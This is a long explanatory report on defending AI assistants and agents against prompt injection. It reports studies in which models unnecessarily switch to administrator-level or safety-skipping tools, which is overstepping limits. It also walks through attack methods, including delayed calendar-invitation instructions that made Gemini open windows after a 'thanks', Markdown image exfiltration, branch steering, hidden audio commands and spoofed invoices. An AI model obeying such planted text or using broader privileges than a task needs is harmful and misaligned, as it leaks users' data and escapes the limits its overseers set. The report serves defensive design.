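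The design works around this by having a planning model that has never seen the report study the code and the typed message, then write three possible repair plans in ordinary language. A quarantined model that has seen the report picks the best plan and returns only its number. The privileged agent thus gets a detailed free-text plan into which the attacker could not insert any words.

Even so, the protected agent fixed only 66% as many bugs as the ordinary one, which is a large loss. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the test, which uses bug reports from real projects, where the explanation in ordinary language matters a great deal to the repair.

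Jacob and colleagues used fixed attack texts, not adaptive ones, so the zeros in the table mostly confirm that the separation was built correctly. The reason to expect zero against a cleverer attacker is the design. The tests also counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its planted goal, such as adding an extra file to the repaired project.

### Short hints instead of fixed types

Several of the same researchers later tried letting a little free text through. Hu and colleagues pair an exploring agent, which reads the bug report, with a safe agent, which can edit the code but never sees the report. The exploring agent follows the safe agent's work and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters at each step. Even a short hint can be useful because it can leave out information the safe agent already has.

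On 232 debugging tasks with GPT-5.2, this pair fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary agent. When the researchers allowed no communication between the two, the safe agent fixed none. Predetermined attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time against the ordinary agent and never against the pair. Running the pair cost about twice as much as running the ordinary agent.

The design regains usefulness by giving up the guarantee. It relies on current models rarely falling for very short injections and on a detector catching many of the rest. In an adaptive test, Hu and colleagues planted text that made the exploring agent copy out a hint they had optimised in advance. The safe agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. They reran those 11 tasks five times each and the attack never succeeded again, so the failures seem to be partly due to chance, but an attacker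 who can file many bug reports can keep trying until one works. The character limit also applies to each hint separately, so the safe agent could receive 4,000 characters over 40 steps.

### Correct format, false content

Even an attacker who can't get instructions through to the privileged agent can still feed it false information. A false bug report, for example, can lead it to repair code that works. Jacob and colleagues exclude this from their definition of prompt injection and list it among their method's limitations. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgement manipulation" for text that sways an agent's decision without containing a command. Counting bits doesn't help much here, because a one-bit "yes" can approve a payment.

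Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice with the attacker's account number on it. When the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the agent's plan is correct, but the money goes to the attacker. SPA blocks such payments by rejecting any plan in which an untrusted value would reach a sensitive action. With this rule, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but utility dropped from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many legitimate tasks, such as paying a genuine invoice, require acting on a value that came from outside.

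Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar weakness. Because the windows that will appear can't be predicted, the privileged model writes a plan with branches, such as dismissing a cookie notice if one appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack it calls branch steering, in which the attacker can't add a branch but can disguise an advertisement as the cookie notice. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 such attacks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Separating the privileged and quarantined models made almost no difference. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against an agent with that separation and 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent.

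A step can be unsafe even if it was in the plan. Zingrillo and colleagues addressed this by limiting which values and destinations each branch may use before the agent sees any untrusted content. Attack success fell to zero, and the agent retained 97% of its utility. They designed both the defence and the test, so a test using someone else's attacks would provide stronger evidence. In the invoice example, the equivalent limit would be a list of suppliers' accounts that the company had checked beforehand.

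Limits on destinations can't help when a lie persuades an agent to do nothing. In *L3M*, the quarantined reader tells another agent whether a bug report describes a new fault in a particular component. A sentence planted in the report can change the answer from yes to no, and the agent then ignores a real fault without breaking any rule.

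## What harm can output do when it is only spoken or shown?

The simplest restricted mode lets a model answer but not act. When the user asks about Project A, the application shows the summary or reads it aloud and never scans the reply for tool calls. As with a quarantined model's output, a planted call to the send function ends up as odd text and never runs.

This protection fails if other software interprets the reply. Web browsers, terminals, databases and speech engines all treat certain characters as instructions. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on application security, uses the term "improper output handling" for passing a model's output to another component without properly checking or converting it first. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* points out that anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, and so gains indirect access to whatever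 receives it. It advises developers to check the model's output as they would any user's input.

In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of the ten main risks in language model applications. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, improper output handling dropped from fifth place to tenth, although the entry now covers more, including terminals and programs that automatically fetch outside resources. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and a quarter from a record of real incidents. Invicti thinks the other risks became more urgent and that this one didn't shrink.

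### Browsers

Many chat applications let the model write in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and images. The application then converts the reply into a web page. An image in the reply can leak data without any action by the user. To display it, the browser sends a request to the image's address, which can point to an attacker's server and contain private text. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if the user clicks on it.

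Displaying the reply as plain text prevents both. An application that needs some formatting can convert headings and bold type but drop images and links. If users need links, ordinary code can add them, for example by putting a link to each original email under the summary, using the mailbox's own record of which messages the search returned.

A reply can also contain JavaScript, the language of programs that run in web pages. If the application pastes the reply into a page unchanged, the browser runs the script with the logged-in user's access to the site. Escaping prevents this by replacing each special character with a code that the browser only displays. `<script>` becomes `&lt;script&gt;`, so the user sees the tag and the browser doesn't run it. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, a list of the places a page may load scripts and other material from. The browser enforces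 the list even if the escaping is incomplete.

Escaping has to suit the program that interprets the output. The code `&lt;` is harmless in a web page, but `&` and `;` have special meanings in a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Text that is safe to show in a browser may therefore be unsafe elsewhere, and OWASP tells developers to choose the encoding based on where the output will go.

### Terminals, databases and speech engines

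Many coding agents run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Terminals act on ANSI escape sequences, which begin with an invisible control character and can change colours, move the cursor or erase part of the screen. If an agent prints text copied from an untrusted file, a hidden sequence could overwrite something the user needs to read, such as the command awaiting approval. The application can strip control characters from the model's output, then add its own colours before printing it.

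For databases, the remedy depends on how much of the query the model writes. Parameterised queries work when the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name, but not when it writes the whole query, because there is no separate value to parameterise. OWASP gives the example of a chat feature that turns a user's request into a query deleting every table. A database account with read-only access would stop that query, whatever led the model to write it.

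A shell is harder to make safe, since its purpose is to run commands. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises developers never to run model output automatically, and considers it safer to have the model draft text for a person to review. An application that needs only one particular program can start it directly and pass it the model's text as a single argument, so that no shell reads the text. Coding agents can't avoid running commands, so they need to be confined.

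Many speech engines accept SSML, a markup language with tags for adding pauses, setting pronunciation and playing an audio file from a web address. If the application passes the model's reply to the engine as SSML, a planted audio tag could make the engine fetch a file, much as an image tag makes a browser fetch an image. To prevent this, the application can send the reply as plain text, or escape it and add the pauses with its own code.

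The strictest option is a fixed reply template, such as "You have [number] meetings today, and the first is at [time]". The developer writes the rest of the text and the application checks that the two values are a number and a time, so no words from a calendar entry can reach the screen, the speaker or any interpreter behind them. Templates suit routine questions, but they cannot summarise six emails about Project A.

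### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used their own accounts and devices to test what a stranger's text could do to Google's Gemini assistants in the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. Most of the attacks put the text in the title of a calendar invitation, and some put it in the subject line of an email. The attack took effect after the user asked something ordinary, such as what was next on the calendar. The attacker needed to know only the victim's email address, although a user could set the calendar to keep out invitations from unknown senders.

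The paper rates 14 scenarios by combining the harm each would do with how likely it is. It then re-estimates the ratings with defences in place.

| Rating without defences | Scenarios | Estimated rating with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening the windows at home; leaking emails; a worm that spreads by email | Medium |
| Very high | Leaking details of meetings; phishing | Medium |
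| High | Abusive speech; switching on the boiler; switching lights on or off; locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation stored in the assistant's memory | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) rate high or worse, though the paper gives the figure as 73%. The evidence is stronger for some scenarios than for others. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues rely on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger. They describe the worm as something an attacker could build on the email leak, which in their demonstration sent out one email's subject line. Six of the scenarios require starting other apps on the phone, which worked only on Android.

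The second set of ratings needs more caution, because the researchers did not test Google's repairs. They assumed that five defences they had proposed themselves were in place, including checks for abnormal output and a confirmation step for operations that involve outside data. They then judged that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation to get past all five.

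That judgement determines the result. The method scores an attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, such as equipment and preparation time, and averages the scores. Easier attacks score higher. With the defences, the scores are 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17. Anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". One more point would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and all six medium ratings would become high. Nasr and colleagues broke many published defences, so the estimate of the attacker's difficulty may well be too high.

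### An action that waits for "thanks"

Gemini already had some separation between its parts when the researchers ran their tests. A central model, the orchestrator, planned the work and called separate agents for tasks such as handling the calendar, email and home devices. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working text stayed private. But the calendar agent had to return its results to the orchestrator, and those results included event titles.

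The planted titles exploited this with instructions to act after the user's next ordinary reply. The user asked about upcoming events, and the assistant listed them. The user then said "thanks", and the orchestrator started the home agent, which opened the windows or switched on the boiler.

This happened because the orchestrator received the whole conversation again on the second turn, including the planted title, and this time used its tools. Limiting the first turn to reading and speaking would not have prevented it, because the assistant did nothing else during that turn. Inspecting the user's next message would not have helped either, since the word "thanks" was harmless and really did come from the user.

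A speak-only restriction therefore has to last as long as the untrusted text stays in the model's context. The application can keep the tools off for the rest of the conversation, or delete the calendar results before the next turn. If it deletes them, it must also delete the assistant's reply, which may repeat the planted title. The user then can't follow up with "move the second one to Friday", because the list of events is no longer in the model's context. Storing the events as opaque variables would still allow that request, provided ordinary code works out which event was second.

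Starting a new conversation isn't always enough, because Gemini's long-term memory, called Saved Info, carries over between conversations. An instruction stored there can affect later conversations that never touch the original invitation. Nassi and colleagues suggest that once a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant should be unable to update this memory or start other agents. This rule would have blocked the delayed attacks, but it would also block many legitimate requests, such as checking the calendar and then asking for the heating to come on before the first meeting. A confirmation step would let these requests through but would add an extra question.

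### Google's layers

Google described its defences for Gemini in June 2025. Besides training the model on examples of attacks, it listed five layers:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out.
- Reminders placed around the content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
- The software that displays replies never loads images from outside addresses, and it replaces suspicious links with the words "suspicious link removed".
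- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- When a defence has stopped something, a notice tells the user and links to an explanation.

The first two measures depend on a model's judgement and have the weaknesses of any filter or training. The ban on outside images is a firm limit because it applies whatever the model writes. Link removal is firmer than the first two measures but less firm than the image ban. It relies on Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, so it could presumably miss a site that the service has not yet identified.

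According to Nassi and colleagues, these measures were either ineffective or not yet in place during their tests. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a statement printed in the paper, Google called the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them working. Google said it had since improved its handling of links and extended confirmations to risky operations involving a user's documents, messages, other applications or devices. It reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held, but it gave no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributed.

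Asking the user to confirm an action is well suited to the delayed attacks, because a user who has just said "thanks" has reason to be suspicious when asked whether to open the windows. However, people who see many such requests tend to approve them without much thought. The researchers also recommend a countdown with a cancel button before an action and a way to reverse it afterwards, although some actions, such as leaking an email, can't be reversed.

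### Spoken replies

Speech removes some of the risks of a screen, because a listener can't click on a spoken link and a loudspeaker doesn't load images. But a screen can show the sender's address next to a summary, and it lets users check where a link leads before opening it. Listeners hear their own appointments and a stranger's words in the same voice, with nothing to separate them. In one of the Gemini tests, when asked about the user's meetings, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse.

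Ordinary code can restore some of this information. Before the assistant reads aloud a summary of an outside email, the application can announce that the message came from outside the company, using the stored address rather than anything the model wrote. It can also send the original message to the user's phone for the user to check.

Any microphone in the room can pick up a spoken reply, including another voice assistant's. Suppose a speak-only assistant reads out an email that contains a second assistant's wake word (the name that makes it start listening) and a command. The first assistant has no tools, but its restrictions don't apply to the second, which may control the lights or the front door.

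A device can also react to its own speech. This is easier to prevent than a reaction to another company's product, because the device has the exact audio it is playing but no advance record of what the other product will say. It can subtract its own audio from what the microphone picks up, or switch the microphone off while it speaks, though the user then can't interrupt it.

*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voice agent security, distinguishes three facts that a device can't establish just by understanding the words: who or what produced the speech, whether it was meant for the device, and whether the speaker has the authority to give that command. Some systems now try to detect whether speech is meant for them while they process the sound. That would help with a television or a nearby conversation, but not with a planted command that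 begins with the right wake word, because that command is meant for the device. The device still can't tell whether the speaker has authority, which is why assistants limit what they will do on a locked device.

### Instructions hidden in sound

Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when an attacker adds instructions to audio. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents in eight kinds of everyday situation against a nearby attacker who adds sound while the user is speaking to the agent. The attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model and can't control what the user says. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 69.10% of the time on average.

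The agents in this test requested actions inside a sandbox, so the figure measures how often a model chose the attacker's action. A real product might have blocked some of those actions or asked for confirmation. Selected attacks also worked on the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent, and people sometimes failed to notice or understand the added instructions. The voices in the main test came from a speech synthesiser, so one assistant's speech could plausibly trigger another assistant, although the study didn't measure how often this happens by accident.

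In the other study, the attacker alters a recording that the user later gives to the assistant, such as a meeting, a video or a piece of music. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this attack on 13 models that process sound directly. The attack's average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, even though the attacker didn't know what the user would ask. The altered recordings sounded natural, so a user who listened to one first would probably not notice the change.

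These attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's internal parameters, which is a much stronger assumption than in the first study. Many companies publish their audio models or closely related ones, so this assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to run sensitive searches, download malicious files and email out a user's information. The success rates of the two studies aren't comparable, because the attackers, models and situations differ.

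Liu and colleagues propose a defence that separates overlapping sounds, compares the voices' characteristics and checks whether the instructions come from a consistent speaker. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, so it can work for guests. Its accuracy at detecting attacks was 96% at best. False alarms rose when many people were talking at once, which is common in kitchens, cars and offices. The check also seems poorly suited to recorded meetings, where several voices are normal.

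Designs that protect against untrusted text should also work for recordings. The application can give the file to a quarantined model and treat any transcript or summary it returns as untrusted. Live conversation is harder to separate this way because the user's commands and the background noise arrive through the same microphone. For live conversation, limiting which actions a voice command can trigger without on-screen confirmation is more reliable.

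### False statements to the listener

If the Gemini assistants had been limited to speaking for the whole conversation and could not store memories, 11 of the 14 attack scenarios would have failed, including all four critical ones. Each of the 11 requires the assistant to change the calendar or its memory, control a device or open an application. Abusive speech, spam and phishing would still have been possible, because their harm comes from the words themselves.

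Nassi and colleagues rated phishing a very high risk even though the victim has to cooperate by giving away a password or card number. They argue that people trust Google's assistant more than an unexpected text message. They rated disinformation lowest, but described its impact inconsistently. The impact is minor in the paper's text, which would make disinformation a medium risk under their own scheme, but negligible in the summary table.

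OWASP treats false output as a separate problem from unsafe handling of output. According to a summary of the new list by Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for agents, improper output handling concerns what other software does with the text, while misinformation concerns text that is wrong but credible enough to influence a decision. Misinformation ranked close to the bottom in a vote of practitioners but near the top in the record of incidents, and it ended up seventh on the list.

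Escaping output or showing it as plain text does nothing to stop a false statement, and a template can only narrow what the statement is about. An assistant with no tools could have read aloud the fake payment item from the invoice email that Barracuda found, and an employee could then have made the payment. The company would need a safeguard in the payment process, such as calling the supplier on a number it already had before changing the account.

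## What do restricted modes in assistants switch off?

An assistant that can only speak or show text can't look anything up or fetch a file. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is less restrictive. It still lets ChatGPT search, read uploaded files and sometimes use connected apps, but it switches off most of the features that could send private data to an outsider. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode launched in February for companies, schools and healthcare organisations. In June OpenAI extended it to personal accounts and to small businesses that sign up online. Apple uses the same name for a separate iPhone setting.

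### The features that go

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, gives these limits:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Searching, though results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep research, which reads many web pages and writes a report | Off | – |
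| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off | – |
| Canvas, a workspace for documents and code | Users can't let its code reach the network | Work that needs no network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | Analysing files the user uploads |
| Connected apps, such as email | Limits depend on the type of account | Whatever those limits allow |

The mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or the user's ability to share a conversation. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings.

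### Why stored pages block a leak

With live browsing, a misled model could leak private text by putting it in the address of a web page it requests, just as it could with the address of an image. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT instead looks for the page among copies OpenAI already holds. A misled model can still request an address containing private text, but the request stays inside OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server doesn't receive it.

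OpenAI calls this deterministic because software turns the features off regardless of what the model outputs. Repeated attempts might get an attacker past a filter, but they don't help here because no live request can leave. OpenAI turned some features off entirely because it couldn't make this kind of guarantee for them.

Willison (2026) approves of the design because no AI system decides whether data may leave, so an attacker can't trick one into releasing it. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting data. OpenAI comes close to conceding this when it writes that some network features carry risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

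The guarantee covers only the routes that OpenAI has closed. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November that researchers at the security company Check Point had found data could leave through a feature the mode didn't restrict. OpenAI has since fixed this. OpenAI warns on its help page that connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques may still pose a risk.

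Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model. A stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain them, and they can make an answer wrong. Because memory stays on, a planted instruction could in principle be saved there and affect a later chat with the mode turned off, much as Gemini's Saved Info carried instructions between conversations. Administrators can restrict memory separately.

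### Apps that administrators can allow

A company's administrator applies Lockdown Mode by creating a special role and assigning people to it. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every connected app, because some jobs depend on them. The administrator chooses which apps people in that role may use, and which actions within each app. If someone has another role that permits a feature the Lockdown role restricts, the restriction still applies.

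OpenAI's advice depends mostly on who could see the result of an action. OpenAI recommends against connecting any app the company doesn't trust, and against writing anything where an attacker could read it. It rates writing as a medium risk if only trusted people can see the result. Reading from a trusted app is safer because it changes nothing, although it can give the model sensitive data that another tool might leak.

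Suppose an administrator lets ChatGPT search a mailbox but not send from it. The outside message about Project A can still distort the summary, but ChatGPT can't forward the colleagues' messages. If the administrator then lets ChatGPT comment on documents shared with suppliers, a misled model could leak the messages in a comment. Software still enforces the rules, but the protection now depends on the administrator knowing who can read each document.

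Personal accounts don't offer these choices, and the rules for them have become less clear. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the mode allowed connections that used data already copied to OpenAI, but blocked live connections and all writing. According to OpenAI's current page, the mode blocks live access and writing only "when those actions conflict with its security protections", so a user can't tell exactly which actions will work. The page also doesn't mention a June rule that nobody could have Lockdown Mode and Developer Mode on at the same time.

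### Network settings in Codex

A coding agent often needs the internet to download the packages (ready-made pieces of software) that a project uses. When Codex runs on OpenAI's computers, setup scripts first install these packages with full internet access, and the agent then starts work offline. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the system removes any passwords or keys supplied for the setup before the agent starts.

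OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes two ways for developers to limit the internet access they give the agent. The first is a list of allowed domains, which can start empty, with a preset list of about 70 sites that programmers commonly need, or with no restriction. The second is a limit on the types of request. Codex can allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which web software uses mainly to ask for information. This blocks all other types, including POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which are mainly used to send or change information.

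These limits reduce the ways data can leave but don't eliminate them, because a GET request can carry data in its URL and an attacker may have an account on an approved site. OpenAI advises developers to allow only the domains and request types they need, and to review the agent's output and work log.

When Codex runs on a developer's own machine, the operating system enforces the network block on the agent's commands and any programs they start. Turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. To limit them to chosen domains, the developer must also turn on a second feature, which is off by default. Turning on only the second feature leaves commands offline.

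With both on, a rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it. Codex also blocks addresses on the user's private network by default, and checks whether an approved domain name resolves to one. OpenAI warns that this check can't catch every case, and recommends an additional network filter outside Codex for anyone who expects attackers to use approved domains to reach private addresses.

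Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, it searches an index of stored results, as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode. The default changes to live results if the developer gives Codex full access to the machine.

Comparable single switches from other AI companies are hard to find, but coding agents differ in their defaults. Codex's cloud agent is offline by default, while Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gives its cloud agent internet access and lets it run every terminal command without approval. Cursor acknowledges that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent upload code, and offers optional limits on the domains it can reach.

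### A warning label

Along with Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. The label warns users that a feature has known risks, most often prompt injection, but doesn't stop them from using it. For example, it appears on the Codex screen for turning on internet access, next to an explanation of what will change and when the access is appropriate.

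According to *Elevated Risk labels*, OpenAI offers features with this label as optional early access, outside the standard assurances for its generally available services. A company that turns one on therefore accepts some contractual risk as well as technical risk. OpenAI may remove a label once it decides that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, but it hasn't set a numerical threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate.

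### Locked phones and unfamiliar voices

Voice assistants on phones enter a restricted mode when the phone locks. According to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, Gemini on a locked Android phone can still answer general questions, set timers and control most smart home devices. It asks the user to unlock the phone for requests that involve personal content, such as reading the calendar. It makes calls and sends texts only if the user has allowed this in the settings.

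That makes some calendar attacks harder, because a planted invitation can't reach Gemini through a calendar request until someone unlocks the phone. But Gemini can read and reply to messages in notifications on a locked phone, and a stranger may have written those messages. So Gemini may read a stranger's text while it has control of the heating. Google's help page doesn't explain whether Gemini keeps the two apart.

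Google says its older Assistant won't open other apps or help with Google Photos until the user unlocks the phone. For spoken requests on a locked phone, it gives "personal results" only with Voice Match, which recognises the owner's voice. Personal results include reading messages and adjusting lights or thermostats, so a visitor's voice should not trigger either.

Users can relax these rules. One setting lets Assistant give personal results without Voice Match when someone activates it by touch, so presumably anyone holding the phone could get them. Google's *Get personal results on headphones* describes another setting, which lets users hear their calendar and messages through headphones while the phone stays locked.

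Apple leaves part of the decision to app developers, who can offer Siri a set of actions and require the user to authenticate before a given action runs. By default, according to Apple's *authenticationPolicy*, an action can run on a locked device. If a developer forgets to change the setting, anyone who can reach the phone can run the action, unless another check prevents it.

Apple's system can itself require a confirmation or an unlocked device after a "dynamic risk evaluation", and developers can configure these checks too, according to *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on Apple's developer forum. The answer doesn't describe how the evaluation works, so it's unclear how much of it depends on a model. Users can let Siri send messages without asking for confirmation, through a setting described in Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. The guide also explains how to train Siri on the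 user's voice, but doesn't list any requests that Siri refuses when someone else makes them.

Requiring the user to unlock the phone is a firm limit because a misled model can't supply a fingerprint or a passcode. Voice recognition also works separately from the model's answer, but it is weaker because it may accept a good imitation. Both checks establish only who is asking, so neither helps against a planted calendar invitation once the owner has unlocked the phone and asked about tomorrow's meetings.

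### Who turns it on, and what they lose

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said in February that most users don't need it. In a post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described the group more broadly as people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT. That could include someone who uploads a medical record or a tax return and may never have thought of themselves as a target.

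How much users lose depends on their work. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks questions about them loses very little. A journalist following a breaking story loses live pages and deep research, which may be their main reasons for using ChatGPT. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat and keep it on elsewhere. But the chat that needs live browsing may also contain private documents, and the user has to notice that before turning the mode off.

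Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page reports how many people use the mode, how often attacks succeed with it on, or how many ordinary tasks ChatGPT can still complete. An attack success rate for browsing alone would add little, because the design already rules out live requests. Tests for attack routes OpenAI may have overlooked would be more informative about safety. For someone deciding whether to turn the mode on, the most useful missing figure is the share of tasks ChatGPT can still complete in each kind of work.

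## How is an agent limited to the tools its task needs?

Lockdown Mode removes the same features whatever the user asks for. That works for a chat application with a handful of risky features, but an agent may have dozens of tools, and a tool needed for one request, such as one that sends email, can be dangerous during the next.

Developers can choose which tools an agent may call and restrict the arguments a tool accepts, such as the recipient of an email. They can also add a permission only when the task reaches a step that needs it, and withdraw it afterwards.

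### A policy for one request

Suppose the user asks the email and calendar assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss", and the company directory supplies the boss's address. A policy is a list of rules that software checks before it runs each tool call. For this request, two rules are enough:

```
allow read_calendar when { date == "2026-12-07" }
allow send_email    when { to == ["boss@example.com"]
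                           and cc.length == 0
                           and bcc.length == 0
                           and attachments.length == 0 }
```

The software blocks any call the rules don't allow, so the assistant can't search the mailbox, delete a message or invite anyone to a meeting. The limits on who can be copied matter as much as the limit on the recipient, because without them a misled model could write to the boss and copy in a stranger.

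As with a fixed plan, a planted calendar entry can still change the body of the email. These rules also don't limit how many emails the assistant sends, but a timing rule could withdraw permission to send after the first one.

### Leaving the choice of tool to the model

An agent that always picked the narrowest suitable tool would need fewer rules. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered three tools with narrow access and three with broad access, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip a safety check. Any of the six could complete the task. When a model tried a narrow tool, the simulation could return a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The model had up to five turns to retry, try another narrow tool or switch to a broad one.

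Six of the 11 models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow tools in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Faults made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

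Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce models' unnecessary use of broad tools. When researchers trained one model to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at reducing such use worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Prompting models to prefer narrow tools had less effect, particularly after several faults.

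Real services probably fail less often than these simulated ones did, and newer models may use the broad tool unnecessarily less often. But even a few per cent of the time matters if that tool can export a whole database. A developer who leaves it off the list doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid it.

### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks rules like the two above. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare values, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern, such as any address at the company's own domain. Rules that forbid a call take effect before rules that allow one. Depending on the rule, the software can respond to a refused call by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message. Shi and colleagues used error messages that explain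 the refusal so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

People can write the rules that hold for every task, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. For rules that depend on the task, Progent has a language model draft a policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text.

A user's request doesn't always show which tools the task needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy can allow only a search for that email. If the list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, the agent needs three more tools. Progent then prompts the model to write a new policy. To do so, the model has to read the tool's results, which may include an attacker's text, so it may write a rule that helps the attacker.

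Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. It uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it allows any call that the old one blocked. Adding the send-email tool therefore needs approval, but restricting Slack messages to the user's own account, once the agent has looked up the account name, does not. The developer can have the system approve or deny all such expansions automatically, decide tool by tool, or ask a person.

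Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, whose four task suites cover a bank account, Slack, travel bookings and an office workspace. The original version has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, each pairing a user task with a planted instruction. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and utility hardly changed. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of tools the task needed.

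In these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The comparison of policies therefore blocked nothing, and the low figures reflect how well the model chose the rules. The first draft of the rules, without later updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

Attack success fell to zero when a simulated human reviewer checked the first draft and every expansion. The simulation assumed a careful reviewer who would never let an agent send money to an unrestricted recipient. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would have few requests to read. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that persuade the agent to prefer one hotel over another, because limiting tools cannot stop an attack that uses only what the task allows.

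### What each kind of limit adds

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured the effects of tool lists, argument limits and timing separately. For each task, a language model turns the request into an "intent graph", which lists the steps, their required order, the tools for each step and any limits on arguments. The model receives only the request, the agent's standing instructions and the tool catalogue, so planted text can't add anything to the graph. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the graph in about six microseconds.

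The results below are from 76 test tasks. An ordinary task counts as interrupted if the audit flags any of its calls.

| Limits in force | Attack success | Ordinary tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Tool list | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tool list, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The tool list provided most of the protection. Argument limits roughly halved the remaining risk but doubled the number of ordinary tasks interrupted. The fixed order helped least relative to the disruption it caused, partly because agents often take legitimate steps in a different order from the one the model predicted.

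Many of the interruptions came from harmless lookups, so Shavit let tools that only read the user's own data skip the audit, since an attack does its damage when the agent writes or sends something. With a tool list and argument limits, the exemption reduced interrupted tasks from 32.9% to 25.4%, and the audit caught as many harmful steps as before. The exemption can't cover a tool that fetches web pages, because the web address it requests can carry private data out. Exempting that tool too, in the strictest design, raised the share of attacks that reached their harmful step from 2.0% to 5.8%.

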